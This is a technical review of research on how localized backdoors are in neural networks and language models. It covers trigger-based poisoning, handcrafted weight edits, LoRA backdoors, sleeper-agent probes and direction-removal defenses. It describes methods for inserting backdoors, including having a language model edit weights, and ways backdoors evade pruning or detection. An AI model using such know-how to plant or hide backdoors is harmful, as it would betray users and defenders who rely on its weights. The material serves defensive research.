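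There are two possible reasons why a circuit can produce the backdoor alone but not as part of the cleaned model. The few removed neurons might include one the circuit needs, since the rounded figures allow for a small difference. Or the circuit might work only when the rest of the model is inactive and can't counteract it. The penalty slightly favored leaving the circuit's neurons out of the cleaned model (5.5 against 6 for each), so they may have been kept because normal behavior needs them. In either case, the circuit that is sufficient for the backdoor is a poor guide to which neurons a defender should delete.

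### A backdoor in wordless reasoning

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) describes a backdoor that doesn't seem to be localized in any small group of attention heads. The main target is a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that reasons without generating text. Before answering, it makes three extra passes, each time feeding its last vector back in as the next input. The attacker controls the training, chooses "cf" as the trigger, and trains the input vector for "cf" along with the model's other weights until the trigger produces wrong answers. On true-or-false logic puzzles, the trigger flipped every answer that the model would otherwise have got right.

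| Heads removed (of 144) | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 91% | 91% |
| 8 | 79% | 73% |
| 10 | 70% | 63% |

Removing the most important head lowered attack success by only 0.03. Parekh contrasts this with an effect of 0.90 for a token-level backdoor in an earlier study, but the comparison is probably unfair, because *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as suppressing backdoors by ablating roughly 3% of the heads. In this GPT-2 model, 3% is four or five heads, and removing five lowered attack success by 0.09.

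Single heads can matter much more in ordinary language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling one head in a critical layer, by forcing it to spread its attention evenly, reduced attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. This difference in the importance of single heads is real, though the models and ablation methods also differ.

The table doesn't show that the backdoor is spread over many heads. Clean accuracy fell almost in step with attack success, and on a true-or-false task, 70% is not far above guessing. The backdoor could use only a few heads that are also necessary for solving the puzzles, as in the pruning-aware attack on image classifiers. A model with only 144 heads may have little room for a head used only by the backdoor. Parekh also attacked models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but the head ablations are from the 144-head model.

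A linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, perfectly separated triggered from clean inputs after the first extra pass. The backdoor could still be distributed, because the weighted sum can draw on every unit. The test is also easy, because the attacker has changed the input vector for "cf" and a probe might detect a rare token even in a model without a backdoor.

The attack does leave one very localized trace. The altered vector for "cf" is a single row of the model's embedding table, which lists the input vectors for all tokens. A defender with a clean copy of the table could find that row without running the model. After the embedding step, the backdoor is hard to separate from normal processing.

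### Do different backdoors share the same parts?

If several backdoors in a model use the same parts, removing one might disable others. Bouger and colleagues tested this in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. They used eight backdoors in each, and every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The behaviors came in four pairs:

- switching to French or German
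- describing a positive or a negative situation
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing in uppercase or lowercase.

To remove one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the examples contained its trigger, followed by a normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost intact. Training on text without triggers had no such effect, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. In Gaperon-8B, which had two language backdoors from pretraining, removing either one disabled the other and weakened the lowercase backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later.

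The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, usually surviving the removal of the other six, although removing the fixed-sentence backdoors sometimes weakened the others. The transfer must depend partly on the backdoor's behavior, because all the triggers were strings of three odd words. If the model had only learned to ignore such strings, the fixed-sentence backdoors should have stopped working too. Perhaps backdoors that change the style or language of a continuation share a late stage that producing a memorized sentence doesn't require.

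The form of the trigger may still matter. When Bouger and colleagues used a row of ten owl emojis to trigger the positive-sentiment backdoor, removing the French backdoor had little effect on it, but removing the positive-sentiment backdoor weakened the French one. This result comes from a single pair of backdoors, whose behaviors were only loosely linked to begin with.

Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the output of every head and MLP on a given trigger. They then summed the differences between these changes and those caused by removing that trigger's own backdoor. The smaller the total, the more likely the backdoor was to have stopped working, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.96 in the six models. A correlation is expected, since a removal that disables a backdoor has to change how the model processes its trigger. The measure also records only the size of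 each change, so two removals could alter the same head in different ways and still look alike. The experiments are better evidence that backdoors interact than that they run through the same few heads.

*Backdoor Collapse* offers more direct evidence about attention heads. Disabling one head in a critical layer had an effect of at most 60% before a procedure that made backdoors cluster together inside the model, and about 95% afterward. The parts that backdoors share may therefore be more localized than the parts of a single backdoor, at least when a defender encourages the sharing.

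### Triggers, behaviors and model size

A trigger can affect many more heads than the attack depends on. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the attention patterns of pairs of heads in backdoored versions of Llama2-7B. For a backdoor triggered by an inserted word, the most similar 1% of pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.915 on clean inputs and 0.992 on triggered ones, where 1 means identical. If they compared all 1,024 heads with one another, that 1% is over 5,200 pairs, which must involve at least 103 heads. The similarity shows that many heads respond to the trigger, but many of these may not influence the output.

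Jin and colleagues report that inserted trigger words attract much of the attention of certain heads, while triggers that span a whole sentence disperse it. Defenses that prune heads that focus on one token therefore work less well against sentence-level triggers. This might also explain why Yu and colleagues had more trouble with the poetry trigger, though that backdoor also had a different target behavior.

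In experiments like these, the trigger and the behavior usually vary together, which makes it hard to tell which of them determines localization. Most of the behaviors are also things the model could already do, such as writing French or refusing a request, so the backdoor only has to connect a trigger to them. A backdoor that required a new skill or a long series of actions might need more parts of the model.

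The Gaperon models allow the best comparison across sizes because all three have the same kind of backdoor. The French and German triggers shared three of their top ten heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. *LLM Forensics* found a similar pattern for features. At a strict threshold, the smallest model had no feature that detected both triggers, while the 8-billion-parameter model had such features in 13 of 27 layers. Larger models may process similar triggers with more of the same components, but this evidence comes from one model family, and the sparse autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter model didn't train reliably.

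None of these models is close to frontier scale. The largest model in the neuron-level removal experiments has 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the analysis of wordless reasoning has 3 billion. The largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion, about 50 times as many as the version that Yu and colleagues tested and 17 times as many as the largest Gaperon. A bigger model has more room for a dedicated trigger detector, but also for backups that take over when a defender removes it.

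## Does the way a backdoor is inserted decide how localized it is?

How a backdoor is inserted affects how localized it is, though probably less than the most striking figures suggest. An attacker who edits weights directly can run a backdoor through one unit per layer, or insert one by changing 0.02% of a language model's weights, whereas poisoned training changes almost all of them. But training on clean data also changes most or all of the weights, and some hand-edited backdoors survive pruning better than poisoned ones. The labels on the poisoned examples may matter too. In language models, the backdoor seems to mix with the model's normal features when the labels are correct and to have more features of its own when they are false.

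Few studies change only the insertion route while keeping the trigger and target fixed. The closest ones measure different things. Some count changed weights, some prune units, and one sorts the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract from a layer's activations.

### False labels and correct labels

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared poisoning with false labels (dirty-label) and with correct labels (clean-label) in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used three datasets (news stories, film reviews and safety-related instructions) and three kinds of trigger (a rare token, a phrase and a sentence style), which gave 27 backdoors of each type. The fine-tuning settings were the same for all of them, so this is one of the better-controlled comparisons of ways to insert a backdoor, though it measures SAE features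 rather than neurons.

To separate the effect of the trigger from that of the poisoned weights, they ran a clean model and a poisoned one on each input, with and without the trigger. In each of the four conditions they computed a margin g, which is the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct one. Writing the model first (P for poisoned, C for clean) and the input second (T for triggered, C for clean), the interaction between trigger and weights is

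I = [g(P,T) − g(P,C)] − [g(C,T) − g(C,C)]

The interaction is how much more the trigger raises the margin in the poisoned model than in the clean one. For a phrase trigger with false labels in Gemma-2-9B, the margin rose by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, leaving an interaction of 18.2.

Any working backdoor should have a large interaction, because the trigger shouldn't affect a clean model and the poisoned model should behave normally without it. So the features are more informative. Zeng and colleagues scored each feature by multiplying its activation by how much its direction favors the attacker's label over the correct one. They took the 60 features whose scores changed most between the clean model on clean input and the poisoned model on triggered input, then sorted them into types by their average activation in all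 four conditions. The table gives an example of each type, then the number of features of that type for the three triggers on news stories in Gemma.

| Feature type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger | Number with false labels | Number with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 27–35 | 10–16 |
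| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1–9 | 8–18 |

Interaction features barely activate unless the poisoned model receives the trigger. They were the most common type in all 27 backdoors with false labels, while mixed features were the most common in all 27 with correct labels. Across all models and datasets, interaction features made up 47% of the total with false labels and 21% with correct labels.

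A difference in this direction makes sense because only the trigger predicts false labels, so training favors learning something specific to the trigger. With correct labels, the trigger always appears alongside ordinary evidence for the target class, and the model can strengthen features it already uses for that class.

However, the result is more about shared features than about how many features a backdoor uses. Zeng and colleagues describe clean-label backdoors as more distributed, but they selected about 60 features in every case, so their counts can't show whether one kind of backdoor uses more features than the other. "Mixed" also covers any feature that fits none of the other three categories. An interaction feature must be more than twice as active with both the trigger and the poisoned weights as in any other condition, plus a small allowance. The mixed feature in the table rises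 by 24 when the poisoned model receives the trigger, compared with 14 for the interaction feature, but it starts from a higher level and so doesn't meet this threshold.

### Do the features explain which defenses work?

Zeng and colleagues tried to explain why defenses that stop one kind of poisoning tend to fail against the other. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, that four defenses left in Llama-3.1-8B.

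| Defense | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 94.8 |
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 |
| CROW | 15.6 | 90.6 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 |

According to Zeng and colleagues, BEEAR and CROW work when the trigger response is separate from the model's normal processing, which fits a backdoor made mostly of interaction features. RepGuard is meant to separate entangled features, so it suits backdoors made mostly of mixed features. The other two models showed the same pattern.

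This explanation fits the difference between the label types, but not the smaller differences within one type. Among the clean-label backdoors on news stories in Gemma, the rare token had 10 interaction features and the sentence style had 16. If interaction features are the ones BEEAR can remove, it should have done better against the sentence style. But after BEEAR, the attack still succeeded 89.4% of the time with the rare token and 92.8% with the style. This gap is small, and a stronger test would change the mix of features while keeping the labels the same.

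Zeng and colleagues also reset the most suspicious features to the values they have in a clean fine-tuned model, which left no backdoor with a success rate above 15.4%. In Llama, the average success rate was 3.5% with false labels and 5.1% with correct ones, so both kinds of backdoor depend on features that a defender can identify. But they chose these features by how unusual their activations were, ignoring the four types, so the intervention doesn't test the classification. The more features they reset, the less the result shows about localization, because replacing enough features with a clean model's values is close to running the clean model.

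The label effect had the same direction in every check that Zeng and colleagues ran, but its size is uncertain and the exact feature counts may be unreliable. In Gemma, the share of interaction features was 31 percentage points higher with false labels under the thresholds in the main analysis, but only 10 to 21 points higher under the 15 other combinations they tried. Some of the checks also contradict the paper's own rule. Under that rule, raising the minimum activation can only disqualify interaction features, yet the share of these features in Llama's dirty-label backdoors rose from 38% to 96% as the minimum rose from 0 to 1. Either the checks used another rule or some of the numbers are wrong. The paper's comparison of defenses also lists identical undefended success rates for all three models, although the rates elsewhere in the paper differ.

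For image classifiers, the evidence on labels comes from how well backdoors survive defenses. When Xu and colleagues used a small picture of a car as the trigger, neither correct nor false labels consistently made the backdoor more resistant to the defense FT-SAM. When the target class was "airplane", the backdoor kept a 31% success rate with correct labels and 7% with false ones. When the target was "automobile", the rates were 9% with correct labels and 12% with false ones.

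### Editing weights by hand

An attacker who edits the weights directly, instead of relying on training to place the backdoor, can make it about as localized as a backdoor can be. DFBA, an attack in Xu and colleagues' comparison, edits one neuron in every layer except the last, so it needs only about 17 units in an 18-layer network. All four pruning defenses stopped it, and three of them lowered clean accuracy by only 0.03 points, so the units those three removed contributed almost nothing to the clean task.

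The same backdoor survived fine-tuning much better. Two of the five fine-tuning defenses left its success rate at 100%, and another left it at 58%. Some of these defenses must first find a trigger or perturbation to retrain the network against, and they may have found the wrong one. Whatever the reason, a backdoor that runs through one unit per layer can survive changes to the whole network, so resistance to fine-tuning is poor evidence that a backdoor is distributed.

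Other hand-edited backdoors are harder to prune. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of trained networks and compared the results with backdoors from ordinary poisoning. Their attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. They then applied the pruning defense of Liu and colleagues to the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy dropped by 5%. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the networks for five epochs. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, for their convolutional networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

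| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned, after pruning | Handcrafted, after pruning | Poisoned, after fine-tuning | Handcrafted, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 69 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| SVHN, random pattern | 80 | 89 | 97 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, square | 95 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93 | 84 | 82 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96 | 82 | 85 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98 | 81 | 96 | 92 |

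After pruning, the handcrafted backdoors were 9 to 27 points stronger than the poisoned ones on SVHN and 5 to 17 points weaker on CIFAR-10. If hand editing always made backdoors more distributed, or always less, we would expect the difference to have the same sign on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less clean because Hong and colleagues optimized the triggers for their handcrafted attacks on that dataset. They didn't do this on SVHN, so the cleaner evidence covers only two triggers on one type of network.

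The pruning results are also weak evidence of how many units the backdoors use. Hong and colleagues deliberately avoided the dormant filters that pruning removes, so their backdoors may have survived because they used active units, as the pruning-aware attack of 2018 did. They report targeting only 3% to 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer, which is more than DFBA's one neuron per layer but still a small minority.

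On CIFAR-10, the handcrafted backdoors did worse than the poisoned ones for all four triggers after pruning, but better for three of the four after fine-tuning. A single scale from "localized" to "distributed" can't explain both results.

### Counting changed weights

Insertion routes differ most when researchers measure localization by counting weights. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) compared poisoned fine-tuning with direct edits made by a language model. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 494-million-parameter model, on sorting news stories into four topics. They kept the trigger word and target topic the same throughout.

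Some of the training used low-rank adapters (LoRA). This method keeps each original weight matrix fixed, trains two thin matrices alongside it, and adds their product to the original. The table counts every weight that differs at all from the starting model. The editor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Change to the model | Starting model | Weights changed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
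| Clean full fine-tuning | pretrained | over 99.99% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| Clean adapter training | pretrained | 69.2% | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Poisoned full fine-tuning | clean, fully fine-tuned | 99.8% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Poisoned adapter training | clean, adapter-trained | 96.7% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Direct edit | pretrained | 0.07% | 100% | 73.4% |
| Direct edit | clean, fully fine-tuned | 0.02% | 100% | 94.5% |
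| Direct edit | clean, adapter-trained | 0.11% | 100% | 95.2% |

The poisoned models and the edited ones misclassified every triggered story, but poisoning changed roughly 900 to 4,000 times as many weights in the matched pairs. Clean fine-tuning, shown in the first two rows, also changed between 69% and nearly all of the weights, without inserting any backdoor. The changes come from training itself, and the count can't separate the few that might matter for the backdoor from the rest. It therefore doesn't show that training distributes a backdoor while editing localizes it.

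Adapter training also changed more weights in the poisoned run than in the clean one (97% against 69%), but the two runs started from different models, so the backdoor may not explain the difference. With full fine-tuning, the poisoned run changed slightly fewer weights than the clean one.

Counting how many weights changed also ignores the size of the changes. Training adjusts every weight whose gradient isn't exactly zero, and weight decay shrinks even those with no gradient. Suppose each of the 100 units in the earlier example has one incoming weight, and training changes one weight by 1 and the other 99 by 0.001. All 100 weights have changed, but the effective count N, applied to the changes, is about 1.0002 because almost all of the change is in one weight.

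Conversely, a sparse edit can reach many units. The smallest edit to Qwen changed 119,300 weights. The model has about 117,000 MLP neurons, each with 1,792 incoming weights, so an edit of that size could rewrite all the incoming weights of about 67 neurons or change one weight in every MLP neuron. The percentage of weights changed would be 0.02% in both cases.

The number of changed weights varies widely even between successful edits of the same network. Wang, Lu and Li had five language models insert the same backdoor into a small digit classifier. All five edits reached a 100% attack success rate and left clean accuracy at 95.0%, but one changed six weights and another changed 8,475. On Qwen, two of the failed edits changed 1.4 million and 11.3 million weights and produced attack success rates of about 1%. These counts reflect how sparingly the editor changed weights as much as they reflect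 the backdoor.

Some attacks limit in advance how many parameters they change. *DBIA* (2021), an attack on transformers, tunes selected neurons that contain no more than 6% of the model's parameters. This shows that 6% is enough for that attack, but a backdoor trained without the limit might use more or fewer parameters.

The models of Wang, Lu and Li have the same trigger and target, so they would suit a test that removes units in order of influence until the backdoor fails. If removing a similar number of units disabled the backdoor in the edited and poisoned models, how the backdoor was inserted would matter much less than the weight counts suggest.

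### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Adapters constrain a backdoor differently than sparse edits do. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers in two smaller matrices, whose product can change all 16.8 million weights. The resulting change to the layer's output always lies within 16 directions, but each direction can involve every unit, so adapter training doesn't force a backdoor into few units.

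Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, studied which parts of an adapter carry a backdoor. They trained math adapters for Llama-2-7B with two backdoors. One made the model mention Amazon when a question concerned OpenAI, and the other made it speak negatively about Joe Biden. They then removed one type of adapter component at a time from all layers. The feed-forward components modify the MLPs, and the query, key, value and output components modify attention.

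| Part removed | Answers that mention Amazon | Positivity about Biden (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Query | 95% | 32.6 |
| Key | 90% | 29.7 |
| Value | 75% | 63.3 |
| Output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35% | 68.7 |

A clean math adapter never mentioned Amazon and scored 76.2 for positivity. Removing the feed-forward part undid most of both backdoors without hurting math performance, which stayed slightly above the clean adapter's. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward part contributes most to the backdoor and that the backdoor is naturally separable from the math task.

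The separation from math is the stronger of these conclusions. The feed-forward part is also the largest. If it covers all three feed-forward matrices at the same rank as the rest, it has about 58% of the adapter's weights, and each attention part has about 10%. Removing the feed-forward part undid 83% of the shift in sentiment, but removing the value part undid 71% and removing the output part undid 61%. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so the backdoor probably needs several parts working together. The test set for the Amazon backdoor may also have been small, because its percentages are all multiples of 2.5, as they would be with 40 questions.

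This experiment didn't include a fully fine-tuned model with the same backdoors. Wang, Lu and Li compared adapters with full fine-tuning, but only by counting weights. There seems to be little evidence on whether using adapters or full fine-tuning affects how many units a backdoor needs. Settings within each method could matter as much, since the learning rate and starting weights influence whether fine-tuning builds new features or slightly adjusts old ones.

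### Poisoning every layer

Training can also influence how deep in the model a backdoor forms. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) studied attackers who release a poisoned language model that users then fine-tune on clean data. Ordinary poisoning trains only the model's final output to give the attacker's label. Their layerwise version trains the model so that a classifier can recover that label from every layer's output. They used the same triggers for both methods on BERT, a 2018 language model common in text classification.

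On film reviews, the layerwise backdoor survived clean fine-tuning much better than the ordinary one when the attacker and user had the same dataset. With short reviews, the trigger flipped 56.5% of labels after layerwise poisoning and 12.0% after ordinary poisoning. It flipped 8.9% in an unpoisoned model, so the ordinary backdoor was nearly gone. With longer reviews, the rates were 44.0% and 17.7%. The layerwise advantage was small when the attacker used the short reviews and the user the longer ones (15.0% against 11.0%), and it disappeared in a spam-detection test, where both backdoors flipped more than 80% of labels. The spam test used half the learning rate, which may have been too low to erase either backdoor.

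To explain the results, Li, Song and colleagues point out that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers, so a backdoor in the lower layers should survive it. But the flip rates only measure that survival, so they don't show how many units or layers the backdoor needs. Requiring every layer to reveal the attacker's label forces the model to recognize the trigger early. Once the first layer has done that, the others only have to pass the result along, so the trigger detector could still be a few units in one layer. The Gaperon models learned to recognize their triggers in early layers from ordinary pretraining, so early recognition doesn't require this kind of training.

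## Is a backdoor that is spread over neurons still a single direction?

In the transformers that researchers have tested, removing one activation direction usually stops a backdoor. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) used this method to cut the average attack success rate of 33 image classifiers from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. A similar edit works on language models. But in these experiments, nobody counted how many neurons each backdoor used or trained the backdoors to avoid having such a direction.

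### Why directions and neurons can differ

Every attention head and MLP in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and nothing in this arithmetic favors the individual entries of the vector. Suppose one part writes Wz into the stream and a later part reads from it with a matrix U. We can rotate the whole stream with a matrix Q by replacing W with QW and U with UQᵀ. The later part then receives

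UQᵀ · QWz = UWz

which is what it received before, because QᵀQ is the identity. If the trigger shifted a single entry of the stream before the rotation, it may shift all of them afterward, although the network computes the same function. (The normalization steps between layers complicate this a little.)

The neurons inside an MLP are different because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. One direction in the stream can therefore come from a single neuron or from thousands whose outputs add up.

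A network may also represent more features than its stream has dimensions. It then can't give each feature its own axis, so the features have to overlap, which is called superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic for this reason, meaning that each neuron contributes to several features depending on the context.

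Real residual streams do have preferred axes to some extent. Caples and Neuhaus note that some entries of the residual stream are much larger than others, which the theory doesn't predict. Earlier work at Anthropic had suspected the Adam optimizer of causing this, since it scales its updates separately for each entry.

### How to compute and remove a direction

Let xᵢ be a layer's activation vector for clean image i, and xᵢ′ the vector for the same image with the trigger. The average difference over n images is

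r = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ′ − xᵢ)

Averaging tends to cancel effects that vary from image to image and keeps the effect that the trigger has on all images. The average, r, is the constant shift that best fits the individual differences by least squares.

To remove the direction, first scale r to length 1. When a part of the network writes Wz into the stream, the component along r is rᵀWz, and subtracting it leaves Wz − r(rᵀWz). The same result comes from changing the weights once:

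W_new = W − r rᵀ W

Since rᵀr = 1, multiplying the edited matrix by rᵀ gives rᵀW_new = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0. Karayalçin and colleagues make this edit to the embedding layer and to the output matrix of every attention and MLP block, so none of these matrices can produce output along r. Bias terms may still add a constant along r, but it is the same with and without the trigger. Researchers had earlier used this edit to stop language models from refusing requests.

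Since almost any trigger produces such a difference, the evidence has to come from what happens when someone adds or removes it.

### Results from 33 vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the network classifies the image from the CLS token's final vector. Karayalçin and colleagues downloaded backdoored models from the BackdoorBench collection. The models covered seven attacks, all with false labels, at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The averages include only models whose attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

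For each model, they took r from the layer where steering with it suddenly became more effective, then removed that one vector from the whole network. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of triggered images the edited network assigned to their original class.

| Dataset | Models | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
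| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 95.4 → 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 78.6 → 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 → 1.3 | 70.7 → 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 → 6.7 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 64.7 |

The exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the data poisoned, the edit only reduced its success rate from 99.5% to 53.9%. The success rate of every other attack fell below 5%, so the blended models on CIFAR-100 must have kept an average success rate above 50% and account for most of the 6.7% in the bottom row.

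A blended trigger covers the whole image and looks different in every patch, so the network has to detect different things in different places. Karayalçin and colleagues use this to explain how such triggers behave in early layers. It might also explain why one direction wasn't enough here, though one direction was enough for the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-10.

Steering gave weaker results than the weight edit. Adding r to the CLS token of clean images at one layer sent 67.6% of them to the target class, and subtracting it from triggered images restored the original label for only 21.3%. Steering all the tokens raised these figures to 93.7% and 53.8%. But the all-token version uses a separate vector for every patch position, so it doesn't test a single direction shared by all positions. In the earliest layers, it comes close to pasting traces of the trigger back into the image. Karayalçin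 and colleagues didn't tune the steering strength or steer at several layers, so a better-tuned version might work better.

Clean accuracy can also stay high when the edit damages recognition of the target class. For the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, the paper lists a recall figure that appears to be the share of target-class images the network still recognizes. After the edit, this figure fell from 90% to 0% for one patch trigger, TrojanNN, and from 75% to 14% for WaNet. A network that never predicts the target class is immune to the attack, and on CIFAR-100 it loses at most one point of clean accuracy. In such models, the edit may have removed the ability to recognize the class along with the backdoor. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing because losing a whole class there would lower clean accuracy by nearly 10 points, and it stayed close to its original level in every model.

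### Backdoor directions and refusal in language models

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) applied the same idea to 4-billion-parameter language models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They inserted three backdoors, which made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests, or put a fake secret key into code. For each backdoor they used two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a line stating the current year.

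Their method, NEEDLE, computes a separate direction b for each layer by comparing average activations over the tokens of triggered and ordinary responses. It then edits layers 12 to 34. "A single direction" here means one per layer, whereas Karayalçin and colleagues removed the same vector everywhere. NEEDLE reduced average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, while scores on capability tests fell by less than 1% on average. Fine-tuning the models to answer triggered prompts normally left average attack success at 29% to 30%.

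In a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, deleting only the backdoor direction b lowered attack success to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful answers to dangerous requests by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse. This overlap is unlikely to be chance, because two unrelated directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

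Kim and colleagues describe refusal with four directions. One is the average difference between refusing and complying, and the other three capture how that difference varies between prompts. Most of the overlap lay outside the average direction. To protect all four, NEEDLE puts them in the columns of a matrix R and takes the part of b that is perpendicular to them:

u = b − R Rᵀ b

W_new = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

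The new weights write nothing along b, because bᵀu = ‖u‖², and write the same as before along the refusal directions, because Rᵀu = 0. Harmful answers still rose by 11.6 points when only the average refusal direction was protected. They rose by 5.8 points when all four were protected and further corrections were made as the edit moved up through the layers.

The formula also implies that the method should struggle more as b overlaps more with refusal, because u becomes shorter and the edit has to be larger. If u has length 0.5, the edit is twice as large as with no overlap. The backdoor whose behavior is refusing was indeed the hardest to remove. It still had a success rate of up to 15.5% in Qwen, while the code backdoor fell to 0% in both models.

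It is less obvious why insults should overlap with refusals. Perhaps the reason is that neither reply does what the user asked. The averages come from the response tokens, so they would reflect this difference from ordinary replies even if the trigger had nothing to do with refusal.

### Trigger detection or attacker's output?

A direction whose removal stops a backdoor may be used to produce the attacker's chosen output rather than to detect the trigger. Suppose an image classifier computes the score of the target class as c·a, where a is the final activation vector. Removing the direction c makes this score the same for every image. That would normally stop any backdoor aimed at the class, however the network detects the trigger, but the network could no longer recognize the class either. We should therefore expect to find a direction near the output whose removal stops the attack. Finding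 one is interesting only if the network can still produce the target output when it should.

Karayalçin and colleagues have some evidence on this from adversarial examples. They made tiny changes to clean images, without adding the trigger, so that the model would misclassify them. They then measured the cosine between the resulting shifts in activation and the backdoor direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The table shows the average cosines for two of the CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning.

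| Trigger | Layer | Image moved to the target class | Image not moved to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPP (reduced color depth) | 6 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| BPP (reduced color depth) | 11 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| BadNets (patch) | 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| BadNets (patch) | 11 | 0.29 | −0.02 |

For BPP, the tiny changes seem to activate the same mechanism as the trigger from the middle of the network onward. For the patch, the similarity appears only near the end of the network, and Karayalçin and colleagues attribute it mostly to the images being classified as the target class. So the patch's backdoor direction in the late layers is partly a direction for the target class, which any image of that class would share.

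Kim and colleagues plot language models' activations before and after the edit and find that triggered and untriggered responses become indistinguishable. But one axis of the plot is the direction they removed and the other is the refusal subspace, so the plot can't show whether a difference remains in other directions.

A better test would be to train a new classifier to separate triggered prompts from clean ones using the edited model's activations, then do the same with a model that never had the backdoor, since a classifier may detect an odd word there too. If the edited model still had a dedicated trigger detector, a little further training might reconnect it to the behavior. Kim and colleagues list relearning as something still to be tested.

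### Finding a direction without the trigger

Both of these edits require the defender to know the trigger already. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic (2024) tried to do without this knowledge. It used "sleeper agents", language models that it had trained to write vulnerable code or insult the user when a trigger appeared. Anthropic built a direction from generic pairs of statements, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no, and scored each prompt by projecting the model's activations onto this direction.

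The scores separated prompts that would set off the bad behavior from those that wouldn't with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The method worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic attributes this to the models representing, prominently and linearly, whether they are about to misbehave. Anthropic published the work in a series for early-stage research.

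A probe only reads activations, so its success doesn't show that the direction controls the behavior. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions. That direction worked no better than random ones, while a direction built from the trigger did better. Their models differed from Anthropic's, so the original probes may have found something these models lack. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

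Karayalçin and colleagues looked for backdoors in the weights instead. They checked whether early layers write unusually strongly along the vector that the classifier uses to score one class, as if the network had a shortcut to that class. The check detected WaNet and BPP, gave borderline results for another subtle trigger, and failed for patches like TrojanNN. They expect that an attacker who controls training could evade it fairly easily.

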